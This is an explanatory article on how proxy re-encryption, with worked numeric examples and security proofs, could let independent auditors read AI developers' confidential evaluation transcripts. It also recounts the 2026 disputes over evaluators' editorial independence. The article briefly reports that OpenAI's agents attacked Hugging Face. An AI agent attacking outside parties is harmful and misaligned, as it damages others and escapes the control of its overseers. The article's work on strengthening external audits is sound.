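# Proxy re-encryption for auditing confidential AI evaluation data

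## Confidential evaluation data and the parties to an audit

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, and publish some of the results. A developer might report that its model completed a dangerous task in at most 2% of attempts. Regulators, customers and independent researchers have reason to want that figure checked, since the developer profits if people believe it. The evidence is in test records that the developer keeps secret, often for good reason, so an outside auditor needs a way to read them without the developer making them public.

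*Proxy re-encryption* is a cryptographic technique that lets the owner of encrypted files authorise an intermediary, the *proxy*, to convert them so that a chosen person can open them with that person's own key. The owner never hands over a secret key, and the proxy never sees the contents. Cryptographers have studied the method since 1998, but its use for auditing AI evaluations is still only a design, and no published system appears to apply it there. The technique controls who can read the data, but not what they publish. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on.

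### What the records contain and why developers keep them secret

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The records include the test questions, transcripts of what the model wrote and did in each attempt, the scores, and grading notes explaining why each attempt counted as a success or failure. The public usually sees only a summary in the "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, and NPR noted that these reports can give little detail about how the developer reached its results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests more fully. Better reports would help, but they would still be the developer's own account, and nobody can repeat the thousands of grading decisions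 behind a failure rate without the transcripts.

The case for secrecy is partly commercial. Transcripts can expose a model's raw reasoning, the tools its developer gave it and hints of how it was trained. To show the value of such knowledge, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including those in model architecture, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They also consider the design of safeguards sensitive, since competitors could copy it and attackers could use it to get around the safeguards.

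Other records are dangerous in themselves, since a transcript of a successful attempt at a dangerous task may amount to instructions for it. Evaluators who want to find the upper limit of a model's abilities also prefer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the transcripts can contain answers that the public product would withhold. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some safety information is commercially sensitive, and some could help malicious actors.

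Evaluation records contain personal data when a developer builds its tests from real conversations or customers' files. Bucknall and colleagues discuss how rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may obstruct transfers of training data that include personal data. The same difficulty would arise with evaluation records that contain user data.

Test questions need protection for a different reason. They lose their value once the developer has seen them. If the questions end up in training data, a later high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A developer that knows the test can also tune the model to pass it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected the official test and changed the car's behaviour during it. They also note that the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model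 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

### Secrets on both sides

Such questions often belong to the evaluator, so the evaluator as well as the developer may have something to hide. Bucknall and colleagues describe this using sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two overlap (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅), the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. There is also a privacy problem if the owner needs something that the evaluator wants to hide (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅). If both overlaps exist, the parties have a *mutual privacy problem*.

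A developer doesn't strictly need to see an evaluator's questions, but it does want assurance that outsiders are staying within the agreed bounds and handling its secrets safely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluators work, which also lets the developer see their questions. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in March 2025, outside evaluators commonly accessed a model through an interface that the developer ran, so the developer could in principle log everything. Some developers promised certain customers that they would keep no data, but it was unclear whether evaluators got the same promise or could verify it. Evaluators also worked under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked their terms could walk away. The paper concludes that an external evaluation has to protect both parties. Otherwise its result is in doubt, because either the evaluator saw too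 little or the developer saw too much.

One objection is that evaluators also need scrutiny, which secrecy about their methods prevents. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators without exposing their tests. Another objection is that developers know their own models best and could help an evaluator whose plans they knew. Anthropic staff made this point after an early audit by the group now called METR. Bucknall and colleagues answer that wider access would give evaluators much of the same benefit, though evaluators would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew. Their answer seems right for facts about a model, but less so for the skill of getting the best performance out of it.

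One possible remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side what it needs to know. The proxy in proxy re-encryption instead relays records that it cannot read, so the parties don't have to trust it with as much, but it also cannot vouch for the records' contents. Proxy re-encryption protects only the party that encrypted the data. Encrypting the developer's transcripts does not hide an evaluator's questions from the developer, because the model has to receive the questions in readable form, although special hardware may shield them while the model runs.

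### The dispute over publication in 2026

Some outside evaluators could read confidential evaluation data before 2026. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received unredacted sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments for a pilot review. By autumn 2026, the unresolved dispute was over what such evaluators could publish. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the two companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators published, for fear of losing trade secrets.

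Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly spoken of "editorial independence". But Reuters reported that, according to two people who knew of the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

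Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

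On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, and those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

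Three weeks later a separate METR study, which began before that arrangement, showed how much of what an auditor reads can be kept out of its published report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to say so and to describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were, he said, commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Better encryption would have made no difference,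 since METR had already read the evidence.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms, which are close to the kind of audit considered here. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff were to use devices provided by OpenAI to review many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

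Critics thought the access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, writing on 28 November, welcomed the programme but said it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

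All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, and this affects ordinary evaluations. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators use says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Legal duties could make audits less dependent on consent. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, whereas the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators to large developers. Audit duties are more developed in other fields. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and all relevant data.

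### An example with 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer has tested a model on a dangerous task 10,000 times and has an encrypted transcript of each attempt. It issues a *safety attestation*, a signed statement that the model completed the task in at most 2% of attempts, or 200 in total. The developer is the *data owner*, because its key protects the transcripts. A *storage host*, perhaps a cloud company, keeps the encrypted files. The proxy converts encrypted material so that the *auditor* can decrypt the transcripts the developer has authorised it to read. The developer relies on the proxy to follow instructions but does not trust it to see the unencrypted data. One company could be both host and proxy. The public sees the attestation and whatever the auditor is free to publish.

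In this example, each party has a pair of linked keys. Anyone may know the *public key* and use it to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching *secret key* can decrypt the result. Public-key encryption is too slow for long files, so the developer generates a short random *data key* for each transcript and encrypts the file with a fast symmetric cipher, which uses that same key to encrypt and decrypt. The developer then encrypts the data key under its own public key and stores the result beside the file. When the auditor needs access, the proxy converts only the encrypted data key and leaves the file unchanged.

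None of this shows that the auditor is reading the transcripts on which the developer based its claim. Bluemke and colleagues use the term "edit problem" for a recipient's inability to tell whether the sender altered information before sending it. A *hash*, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any length, helps with this problem. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256-bit hashes, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

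A plain hash can reveal a short record, however. Someone who suspects that a score file contains only the word "fail" can hash that word and compare the result with the published hash. A *commitment* prevents this by adding a secret random value. For a record m and a random value r, the developer publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. While r stays secret, c gives outsiders no practical way to learn m. Later the developer reveals r and m to the auditor, who recomputes c and checks that it matches. The developer cannot substitute another record without breaking the hash function. To commit to all 10,000 transcripts at once, the developer can use a list of their hashes as m.

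The protection starts only when the developer publishes c. A developer could delete 300 embarrassing transcripts beforehand and still publish a valid commitment to the rest. Missing records are a practical concern even where nobody suspects bad faith. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters.

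A *digital signature* lets anyone check who signed a text and whether it has changed since. The developer signs the attestation with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The auditor can sign its findings in the same way. A valid signature is not evidence that the text is true. The developer could sign a failure rate of 2% when the transcripts show 5%, and the auditor would have to read the transcripts to find out.

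## How the proxy converts a ciphertext for the auditor

To read the transcripts, the auditor needs their data keys, which the developer has encrypted under its own public key. Ordinary public-key encryption consists of key generation, encryption and decryption. Proxy re-encryption adds an operation that makes a *re-encryption key* and another that uses this key to convert a *ciphertext*, the output of encryption. Ateniese, Fu and colleagues, in *Improved Proxy Re-encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage* (2006, first presented in 2005), define the five operations formally. In an audit they work like this:

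| Operation | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Each party | A number that sets the level of security | A public key and a secret key |
| Encryption | Anyone | The owner's public key and a message | A ciphertext for the owner |
| Re-encryption key generation | The owner | The owner's secret key and the auditor's public key (in some schemes, also the auditor's secret key) | A re-encryption key for that auditor |
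| Re-encryption | The proxy | The re-encryption key and a ciphertext for the owner | A ciphertext for the auditor |
| Decryption | The owner or the auditor | That party's own secret key and a ciphertext | The message |

Let A be the owner and B the auditor, with pk and sk for public and secret keys and rk for the re-encryption key. A scheme is correct if the owner can always decrypt its own ciphertexts, D(sk_A, E(pk_A, m)) = m, and the auditor gets the same message from a converted one, D(sk_B, R(rk, E(pk_A, m))) = m. This definition covers only ciphertexts that the sender formed honestly. Other papers divide a scheme into different algorithms. For example, *Improving the Security of PRE*, by Canard, Devigne and Laguillaumie, lists eight, one of which sets the shared public parameters.

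A proxy that held the owner's secret key could meet both conditions by decrypting the message and encrypting it again for the auditor, but it could then read everything. The difficulty is converting the owner's ciphertext into one for the auditor without decrypting the message.

### The 1998 scheme in small numbers

Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, in *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography*, published the first scheme of this kind in 1998. It is a variant of ElGamal encryption, a public-key method from the 1980s that works with remainders after division by a large prime p. A toy version with p = 23 shows all the steps. Let g = 2. Since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 23, the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, and only the remainder of an exponent modulo q = 11 matters. Division also works with remainders: 1/3 modulo 11 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1. (This follows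 the restatement by Ateniese and colleagues. The 1998 paper reduces exponents modulo p − 1 instead.)

The owner chooses the secret key a = 3 and publishes g^a = 8. The auditor chooses b = 5 and publishes g^b = 9, the remainder of 32. Someone who wants to encrypt the message m = 6 for the owner picks a random number, here k = 4, and computes two values modulo 23:

- m·g^k = 6 × 16 = 96, which leaves 4
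- (g^a)^k = 8⁴ = 4096, which leaves 2

The ciphertext is (4, 2). The first number is the message multiplied by a mask, g^k = 16, modulo 23. The owner recovers the mask by raising the second number, 2, to the power 1/a = 4, which gives 16. Dividing 4 by 16 modulo 23 then gives the message, 6, because 6 × 16 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23.

The re-encryption key is b/a modulo 11, which is 5 × 4 = 20, or 9. The proxy leaves the first number alone and raises the second to this power. 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23, so the converted ciphertext is (4, 6). This works because (g^(ak))^(b/a) = g^(bk), which replaces the owner's secret a with the auditor's secret b. The auditor computes 1/b = 9 modulo 11, raises 6 to the ninth power to get the mask 16, and divides 4 by 16 modulo 23 to recover the message 6. (The converted ciphertext also contains a 6 by coincidence.) The proxy does not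 need to compute the mask. With numbers this small it could find every secret by trial and error, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

The same key works in reverse. The proxy can compute a/b as 1/9 modulo 11, which is 5. Raising the second number of (4, 6) to the fifth power gives 7776, which is 2 modulo 23, so the ciphertext is (4, 2) again. The proxy can do this with anything encrypted to the auditor. If a rival developer sent the auditor a confidential file under the same public key, the proxy could convert that file for the first developer to read.

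Making the re-encryption key, b/a, is also awkward because it depends on both secrets. At realistic sizes the owner cannot extract b from the published value g^b, so the auditor has to take part in the calculation. Anyone who knows the key and one secret can then work out the other. For example, the owner can multiply 9 by 3 to get 27, which leaves a remainder of 5, the auditor's secret. Blaze and colleagues therefore call the scheme symmetric and say that both parties must trust each other. They thought one-way schemes would probably be much more useful, but had not found a secure one. In a message titled *Proxy Cryptography draft available* (1997), Matt Blaze asked whether anyone could think of a practical application for symmetric schemes.

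*NuCypher KMS* (Egorov, Wilkison and Nuñez, 2017), a white paper for a commercial key-management network, describes a simple fix. The owner generates a throwaway key pair and makes the re-encryption key from its own secret and the throwaway secret. The owner also encrypts the throwaway secret to the auditor's public key, and the proxy attaches the result to each converted ciphertext. If the throwaway secret is 7, the re-encryption key is 7/3 = 6 modulo 11, and the proxy turns (4, 2) into (4, 18). The auditor first decrypts the attachment to get 7, then uses 7 to decrypt (4, 18). The owner now needs only the auditor's public key. The proxy could still run the conversion backwards, but it would gain nothing because nobody else encrypts anything to a throwaway key. This method makes the ciphertext longer and requires the auditor to decrypt twice.

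### A one-way scheme from the auditor's public key

Dodis and Ivan proposed a different scheme in 2003. As Ateniese and colleagues describe it, the owner splits its secret key into two shares that add up to it, and gives one to the proxy and the other to the auditor. The proxy uses its share to remove part of the mask, and the auditor removes the rest. This works in one direction only, but the auditor must protect an extra secret for every owner who delegates to it. An auditor who works with many developers would prefer to manage a single key.

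In the 1998 scheme, the proxy needs the number b/a itself. An owner who knows a and the public value g^b can compute (g^b)^(1/a) = g^(b/a), but cannot recover b/a from it. Ateniese and colleagues enabled the proxy to use g^(b/a) directly by using a *bilinear map*, an operation that multiplies two exponents while both remain hidden.

Take two groups, G₁ and G₂, which are sets of values that can be multiplied and divided. Both have the same prime number q of elements, and the powers of one element g run through all of G₁. A bilinear map e takes two elements of G₁ and returns one element of G₂, so that

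e(g^x, g^y) = e(g, g)^(xy) for all exponents x and y.

Z denotes e(g, g). The map e must be quick to compute, and the powers of Z must cover all of G₂, which rules out a map that sends everything to 1. Certain elliptic curves provide such maps. The map accepts only elements of G₁ and its output lies in G₂, so nobody can feed the output back in to multiply by a third hidden exponent.

The first scheme that Ateniese and colleagues built on this idea uses g^(b/a) as the re-encryption key. The proxy pairs it with g^(ak) to obtain Z^(bk), much as in 1998. Because the scheme's security relies on some less standard assumptions, they designed another, which they call the "third attempt". In this scheme, every party has two secret numbers. Each party uses the first to receive messages and delegate access to them, and the second to accept access that others delegate. The owner's secret key is (a₁,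 a₂) and its public key is (Z^a₁, g^a₂). The auditor has secrets b₁ and b₂ and publishes Z^b₁ and g^b₂. The message m is an element of G₂.

1. **Encryption.** The sender picks a random k and raises the owner's public value Z^a₁ to the power k. The ciphertext is (g^k, m·Z^(a₁k)), so the mask is Z^(a₁k).
2. **Re-encryption key.** The owner raises the auditor's public value g^b₂ to the power a₁. The result, g^(a₁b₂), goes to the proxy.
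3. **Re-encryption.** The proxy applies the map to the first part of the ciphertext and the re-encryption key: e(g^k, g^(a₁b₂)) = Z^(a₁b₂k). It leaves the second part unchanged and sends the auditor (Z^(a₁b₂k), m·Z^(a₁k)).
4. **Decryption.** The auditor raises the first part to the power 1/b₂. The b₂ cancels, which leaves the mask Z^(a₁k). Dividing the second part by the mask gives m.

For example, let G₂ be the powers of 2 modulo 23, with Z = 2, and let a₁ = 3, b₂ = 5, m = 6 and k = 2. The mask is 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. Multiplying 18 by m gives 108, which is 16 modulo 23, so the ciphertext is (g², 16). The re-encryption key is g¹⁵, which equals g⁴ because exponents are taken modulo 11. The proxy computes e(g², g⁴) = Z⁸ = 256, which is 3 modulo 23, and sends (3, 16) to the auditor. The auditor raises 3 to the power 9, because 1/5 is 9 modulo 11, and obtains the mask 18. Dividing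 16 by 18 modulo 23 then gives m = 6.

The proxy can't take the last step itself because it doesn't know b₂. The security proofs address whether it could find the mask another way, which depends on how hard certain mathematical problems are.

To convert in the other direction, from the auditor to the owner, the proxy would need g^(b₁a₂). It can't derive this from the key it holds, g^(a₁b₂), which contains neither b₁ nor a₂. The proxy therefore can't convert a rival's files that were encrypted to the auditor under Z^b₁. The auditor doesn't have to take part in making the key, because it publishes g^b₂ once and any developer can use that value to grant it access. The developer does have to check that the public key belongs to the auditor, since it could otherwise authorise an impostor.

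"One-way" here describes only what the re-encryption key can do. Lee (2017), in *Improved Security Notions for Proxy Re-Encryption to Enforce Access Control*, argues that this usual meaning is too weak, because a server could undo a re-encryption if it kept information from earlier ciphertexts and keys. This matters when the owner re-encrypts a file to shut out its previous reader. In an audit, by contrast, the storage host keeps the original ciphertexts on purpose, and the owner is still meant to be able to read them.

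*Privacy-Preserving Patient Identity Management Framework for Secure Healthcare Access* (2026) models its re-encryption on the 2005 scheme. It assumes that the re-encryption key works in only one direction, that the patient can make the key without the recipient's help, and that nobody can convert an already converted ciphertext again.

### Convertible and owner-only ciphertexts

The ciphertext in the steps above is a *convertible ciphertext*. The owner can open it as well, by computing e(g^k, g)^a₁ = Z^(a₁k) and dividing. Under the same public key, a sender can instead make an *owner-only ciphertext*, which the proxy cannot convert:

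- convertible: (g^k, m·Z^(a₁k))
- owner-only: (Z^(a₁k), m·Z^k)

The proxy cannot use the re-encryption key on the owner-only form, because the first part of that form is already in G₂ and the bilinear map does not accept inputs from G₂. The owner decrypts this form by raising the first part to the power 1/a₁, which gives Z^k, and dividing the second part by Z^k. In the papers, the convertible form is "second-level" and the owner-only form is "first-level".

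A converted ciphertext has the same form as an owner-only one, so the proxy cannot convert it again for a third party. If k′ stands for a₁k, the auditor receives (Z^(b₂k′), m·Z^k′), which has the form of a message encrypted directly to the auditor's second key. The 1998 scheme does allow repeated conversion. A proxy that holds b/a and c/b can multiply them to get c/a, which lets it give the holder of secret c access to the owner's files without the owner's consent. In an audit, that person might be a subcontractor to whom the auditor delegated unrelated work.

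A developer could use the two forms to separate its records. For example, it could encrypt the data keys of test transcripts in convertible form and the keys of customer files or notes on model architecture in owner-only form. The owner-only records stay unreadable to the proxy and the auditor even if they pool what they know. Ateniese and colleagues concede that an owner could get the same protection by keeping two key pairs, one for each kind of record, but their scheme saves the owner from managing the second pair.

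The sender must choose between the owner-only and convertible forms when encrypting. If the developer later wants an auditor to see an owner-only record, it must decrypt the data key and encrypt it again in convertible form. A developer could also hide embarrassing transcripts by encrypting their data keys in owner-only form. The two forms have different first parts, so the proxy would detect an owner-only key when trying to convert it, and the auditor could ask why it cannot open a transcript on the published list.

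### Converting the data keys of 10,000 transcripts

Ateniese and colleagues also built the scheme into Chefs, an encrypted file system. Untrusted servers store the encrypted files and give them to anyone who asks. Each file is stored with a "lockbox", which contains the file's data key, encrypted under the owner's public key. A separate access control server holds the re-encryption keys and converts lockboxes for authorised users. The owner keeps the secret key offline and uses it only to make a re-encryption key for a new user.

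The same design fits the audit, where *wrapping* means encrypting one key under another.

1. When a test run ends, the developer's evaluation server encrypts the transcript and wraps its data key in convertible form. The storage host receives both.
2. On a computer without a network connection, the developer makes a re-encryption key from a₁ and the auditor's public value g^b₂. It gives this key to the proxy.
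3. The auditor asks the storage host for, say, transcript 4,217, and sends its wrapped data key to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks that it holds a re-encryption key for this auditor and that the developer's instructions allow the request. It converts the wrapped data key and returns it.
5. The auditor unwraps the data key with b₂ and decrypts the transcript.

The proxy handles little data. In the 2005 conference version of the Chefs design, wrapping turned a 128-bit data key into 512 bits, or 64 bytes. At that size, the wrapped data keys for all 10,000 transcripts total 640,000 bytes. Current security levels require longer wrapped keys, but the total would still be small.

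The scheme encrypts elements of G₂, but a data key is a string of bits. The software can therefore pick a random element of G₂, hash it to obtain the data key, and wrap the element. The auditor recovers the element and computes the same hash.

The evaluation server needs only the developer's public key. It can keep adding transcripts for months, and an intruder who takes over the server won't find a key that opens the earlier ones. The developer can also store records before knowing who the auditors will be. Egorov and colleagues stress this advantage in their similar design, which uses one data key per file. The *ZeroDB white paper* (2016) describes an earlier version for a database, in which each object has its own random key. The server converts these keys one at a time as another user requests them, and the owner can attach an expiry time to the re-encryption key.

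The re-encryption key g^(a₁b₂) is not tied to individual files, so it works on every convertible ciphertext under the developer's public key, including those of future transcripts. If the developer wants an auditor to see only 500 of the 10,000 transcripts, it must rely on the proxy to refuse to convert the rest. The proxy must also keep the re-encryption key from the auditor, who could otherwise convert all the data keys itself. To restrict access more firmly, the developer can use separate key pairs for separate collections, as Ateniese and colleagues suggest for the departments of a large company. With one key pair per model, a re-encryption key for one model's transcripts does not work on another's.

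### Why not encrypt the data keys to the auditor?

The developer already has the auditor's public key, so it could wrap the data keys for the auditor directly and do without a proxy.

Blaze and colleagues considered a related shortcut in 1998, in which the owner encrypts its own *secret key* under the recipient's public key. They objected that the recipient would need extra trusted software to manage other people's secret keys. They also warned that encrypting a secret key this way might leak information about it, and that the known security arguments did not cover this case. These objections are weak against wrapping data keys, because a data key is a random string unrelated to the developer's secret key, and the auditor needs software to handle data keys anyway. The choice between direct wrapping and a proxy therefore depends on how much work each takes and who has to be present.

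Suppose that three auditors are to have access. The developer could encrypt the whole archive under one key and wrap that key for each auditor. It could keep a data key for each file and wrap all 10,000 of them for each auditor. Or it could use a proxy. Simple arithmetic gives these counts:

| | One archive key | 10,000 data keys wrapped for each auditor | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's work for three auditors | 3 wrappings | 30,000 wrappings | 10,000 wrappings and 3 re-encryption keys |
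| Proxy's work | None | None | One conversion per file requested, at most 30,000 |
| Developer's work for a fourth auditor | 1 wrapping | 10,000 wrappings | 1 re-encryption key |
| What an auditor can open | Everything | The files whose data keys the developer wrapped for that auditor | The files whose data keys the proxy converted |

The single archive key takes by far the least computation, and the developer should use it if it doesn't mind all three auditors reading everything. An ordinary computer can easily do 30,000 wrappings, so that total is not a strong argument for a proxy.

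The proxy becomes more useful when auditors ask for transcripts one by one. If each auditor draws a random sample of 500 transcripts after the developer has published its commitment, direct wrapping requires the developer to use its secret key to recover the data keys for the samples and wrap them for the auditors, up to 1,500 times in all. The developer has to be available whenever a request arrives. It also learns which transcripts an auditor has picked before it releases them, so it can delay releasing any that are embarrassing. If an independent proxy already holds the re-encryption keys, the auditors can get their samples without any further action by the developer.

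A simpler arrangement achieves much of this without unusual cryptography. The developer could wrap all 30,000 keys for the auditors in advance and leave them with a gatekeeper, who would release them one at a time. The gatekeeper could not unwrap them, since only the auditors have the right secret keys, and the developer could stay offline.

Adding auditors or transcripts is harder with a gatekeeper than with a proxy. To add a fourth auditor under the gatekeeper arrangement, the developer would have to unwrap 10,000 data keys with its secret key and wrap each of them again. With a proxy, the developer takes the auditor's public key to the offline computer and brings back one re-encryption key. When there are new transcripts, the gatekeeper arrangement requires the evaluation server to know the current list of auditors and wrap every new data key once for each of them. With a proxy, the server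 wraps each new key once, under the developer's public key, and the existing re-encryption keys work for the new file.

A proxy is worth the added complexity when the developer wants to keep its secret key offline while auditors request individual files, especially if auditors or transcripts will be added later. It is hard to justify for a single audit by one known firm that will read the whole archive. A developer that runs the proxy and answers every request itself also gains little, since it could wrap the requested data keys directly. Where auditors read transcripts on the developer's own devices, as Transluce agreed to do at OpenAI, the developer can control access with ordinary logins.

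## What the security proofs guarantee

The proxy in the 2005 scheme cannot remove the mask the way the auditor does, but it might find the mask in a way the designers overlooked. Nobody can list every possible attack, so cryptographers define a *security game*, which specifies what an attacker may see and what counts as success. They try to prove that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice.

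In the basic game for public-key encryption, a referee called the *challenger* generates the owner's keys and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one at random, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, called the *challenge ciphertext*. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. Random guessing works half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is its chance of success minus 1/2. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

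A scheme fails this standard if an attacker can learn even one fact about a hidden record, such as whether its score is "pass" or "fail", because the attacker could choose two messages that differ in that respect and tell which one was encrypted. A scheme without the random number k would also fail, because the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given. Cryptographers call this standard *CPA security*, for "chosen-plaintext attack", because the attacker can have messages of its choice encrypted.

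### The 2005 theorem and its assumptions

For proxy re-encryption, the rules must also specify which re-encryption keys the attacker gets. Ateniese, Fu and colleagues give it nearly all of them. Their attacker has the secret keys of some corrupted users, the re-encryption keys from the owner to honest users, and those from anyone else to the owner. It does not get re-encryption keys from the owner to corrupted users, because these would give those users the owner's permission to read the challenge ciphertext. In an audit, this attacker could be a dishonest proxy that serves an honest auditor and colludes with rival developers.

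Ateniese and colleagues prove that messages stay secret in this game under the *extended decisional bilinear Diffie-Hellman assumption*. The values g^x, g^y and g^z are public, but the exponents x, y and z are hidden. The bilinear map can multiply only two of the exponents, giving Z^(xy) for example. The ordinary assumption is that nobody can feasibly tell Z^(xyz) from a random element of G₂. The extended assumption is that this remains true for someone who also sees Z^(yz²).

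The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that any attacker that wins the game with probability 1/2 + ε can be used as a component of a program, here called the solver, that breaks the assumption.

1. The solver receives g^x, g^y, g^z, Z^(yz²) and a value Q. It has to decide whether Q is Z^(xyz) or random.
2. It sets up the scheme with h = g^z in place of g, so that e(h, h) = Z^(z²) takes the place of Z. It publishes Z^(yz²) as the part of the owner's public key that senders use. This makes y the owner's secret number a₁, although the solver does not know y.
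3. For each honest auditor, it picks a random r and publishes g^r as the auditor's public value. The re-encryption key has to be that value raised to the power a₁. The solver can compute it as (g^y)^r.
4. When the attacker submits two messages, the solver picks one of them, m, at random and returns (g^x, m·Q) as the challenge ciphertext.
5. If the attacker guesses correctly, the solver answers that Q is Z^(xyz). Otherwise it answers that Q is random.

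(The 2005 paper prints the two values in the third step the other way round, which does not give a valid re-encryption key.)

Since g^x equals h^(x/z), the random number in this ciphertext is k = x/z, and the correct mask is Z^(z²·y·x/z) = Z^(xyz). If Q has this value, the ciphertext is genuine and the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. If Q is random, the ciphertext contains no information about m, and the attacker is right half the time. Overall, the solver is right with probability 1/2 + ε/2. An attacker who won 60% of games could be turned into a solver that is right 55% of the time, which the assumption rules out.

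The theorem therefore guarantees security only as long as nobody has a fast way to recognise Z^(xyz). Ateniese and colleagues point out that an existing proof that the ordinary problem is hard extends easily to their version. That proof covers attackers who use only the group operations and the map, but not those who exploit some feature of the particular elliptic curve.

The other half of the theorem protects the owner's secret key, assuming that nobody can feasibly compute a from g and g^a (the *discrete logarithm assumption*). If so, even a proxy working with several auditors cannot compute a₁, though the theorem does not rule out their decrypting messages together. Ateniese and colleagues concede that this guarantee may seem very weak. They argue that it is still useful because standard signature schemes such as Schnorr's require the signer to know the secret number itself. A developer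 that signed its safety attestations with a₁ could in principle let others decrypt without letting them forge its signature. Ateniese and colleagues did not prove such signatures secure, but a developer can avoid the question by using a separate signing key.

### What one converted ciphertext can reveal

The auditor receives converted ciphertexts, and the CPA game does not show the attacker any that go from the owner to a corrupted user. Cohen (2017), in *What about Bob?*, showed how much this omission matters by constructing a deliberately bad scheme that passes the test. He called it the "trivial scheme":

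- The re-encryption key is the owner's secret key, encrypted under the auditor's public key.
- To re-encrypt a ciphertext, the proxy appends the re-encryption key to it.
- To decrypt, the auditor opens the appended part, obtains the owner's secret key, and uses it to open the original ciphertext.

In the small example from the 1998 scheme, the owner's secret is 3, the auditor's is 5, and (4, 2) is the owner's ciphertext for the message 6. Encrypting the owner's secret to the auditor with k = 4 gives (2, 6), so the proxy sends (4, 2) followed by (2, 6). Working modulo 23, the auditor raises 6 to the ninth power to get the mask 16, then divides 2 by 16 to get 3. The auditor can use this secret to decrypt (4, 2) and everything else encrypted to the owner. A developer that authorised the auditor to read one transcript would have given it access to all 10,000, along with any customer files encrypted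 under the same key.
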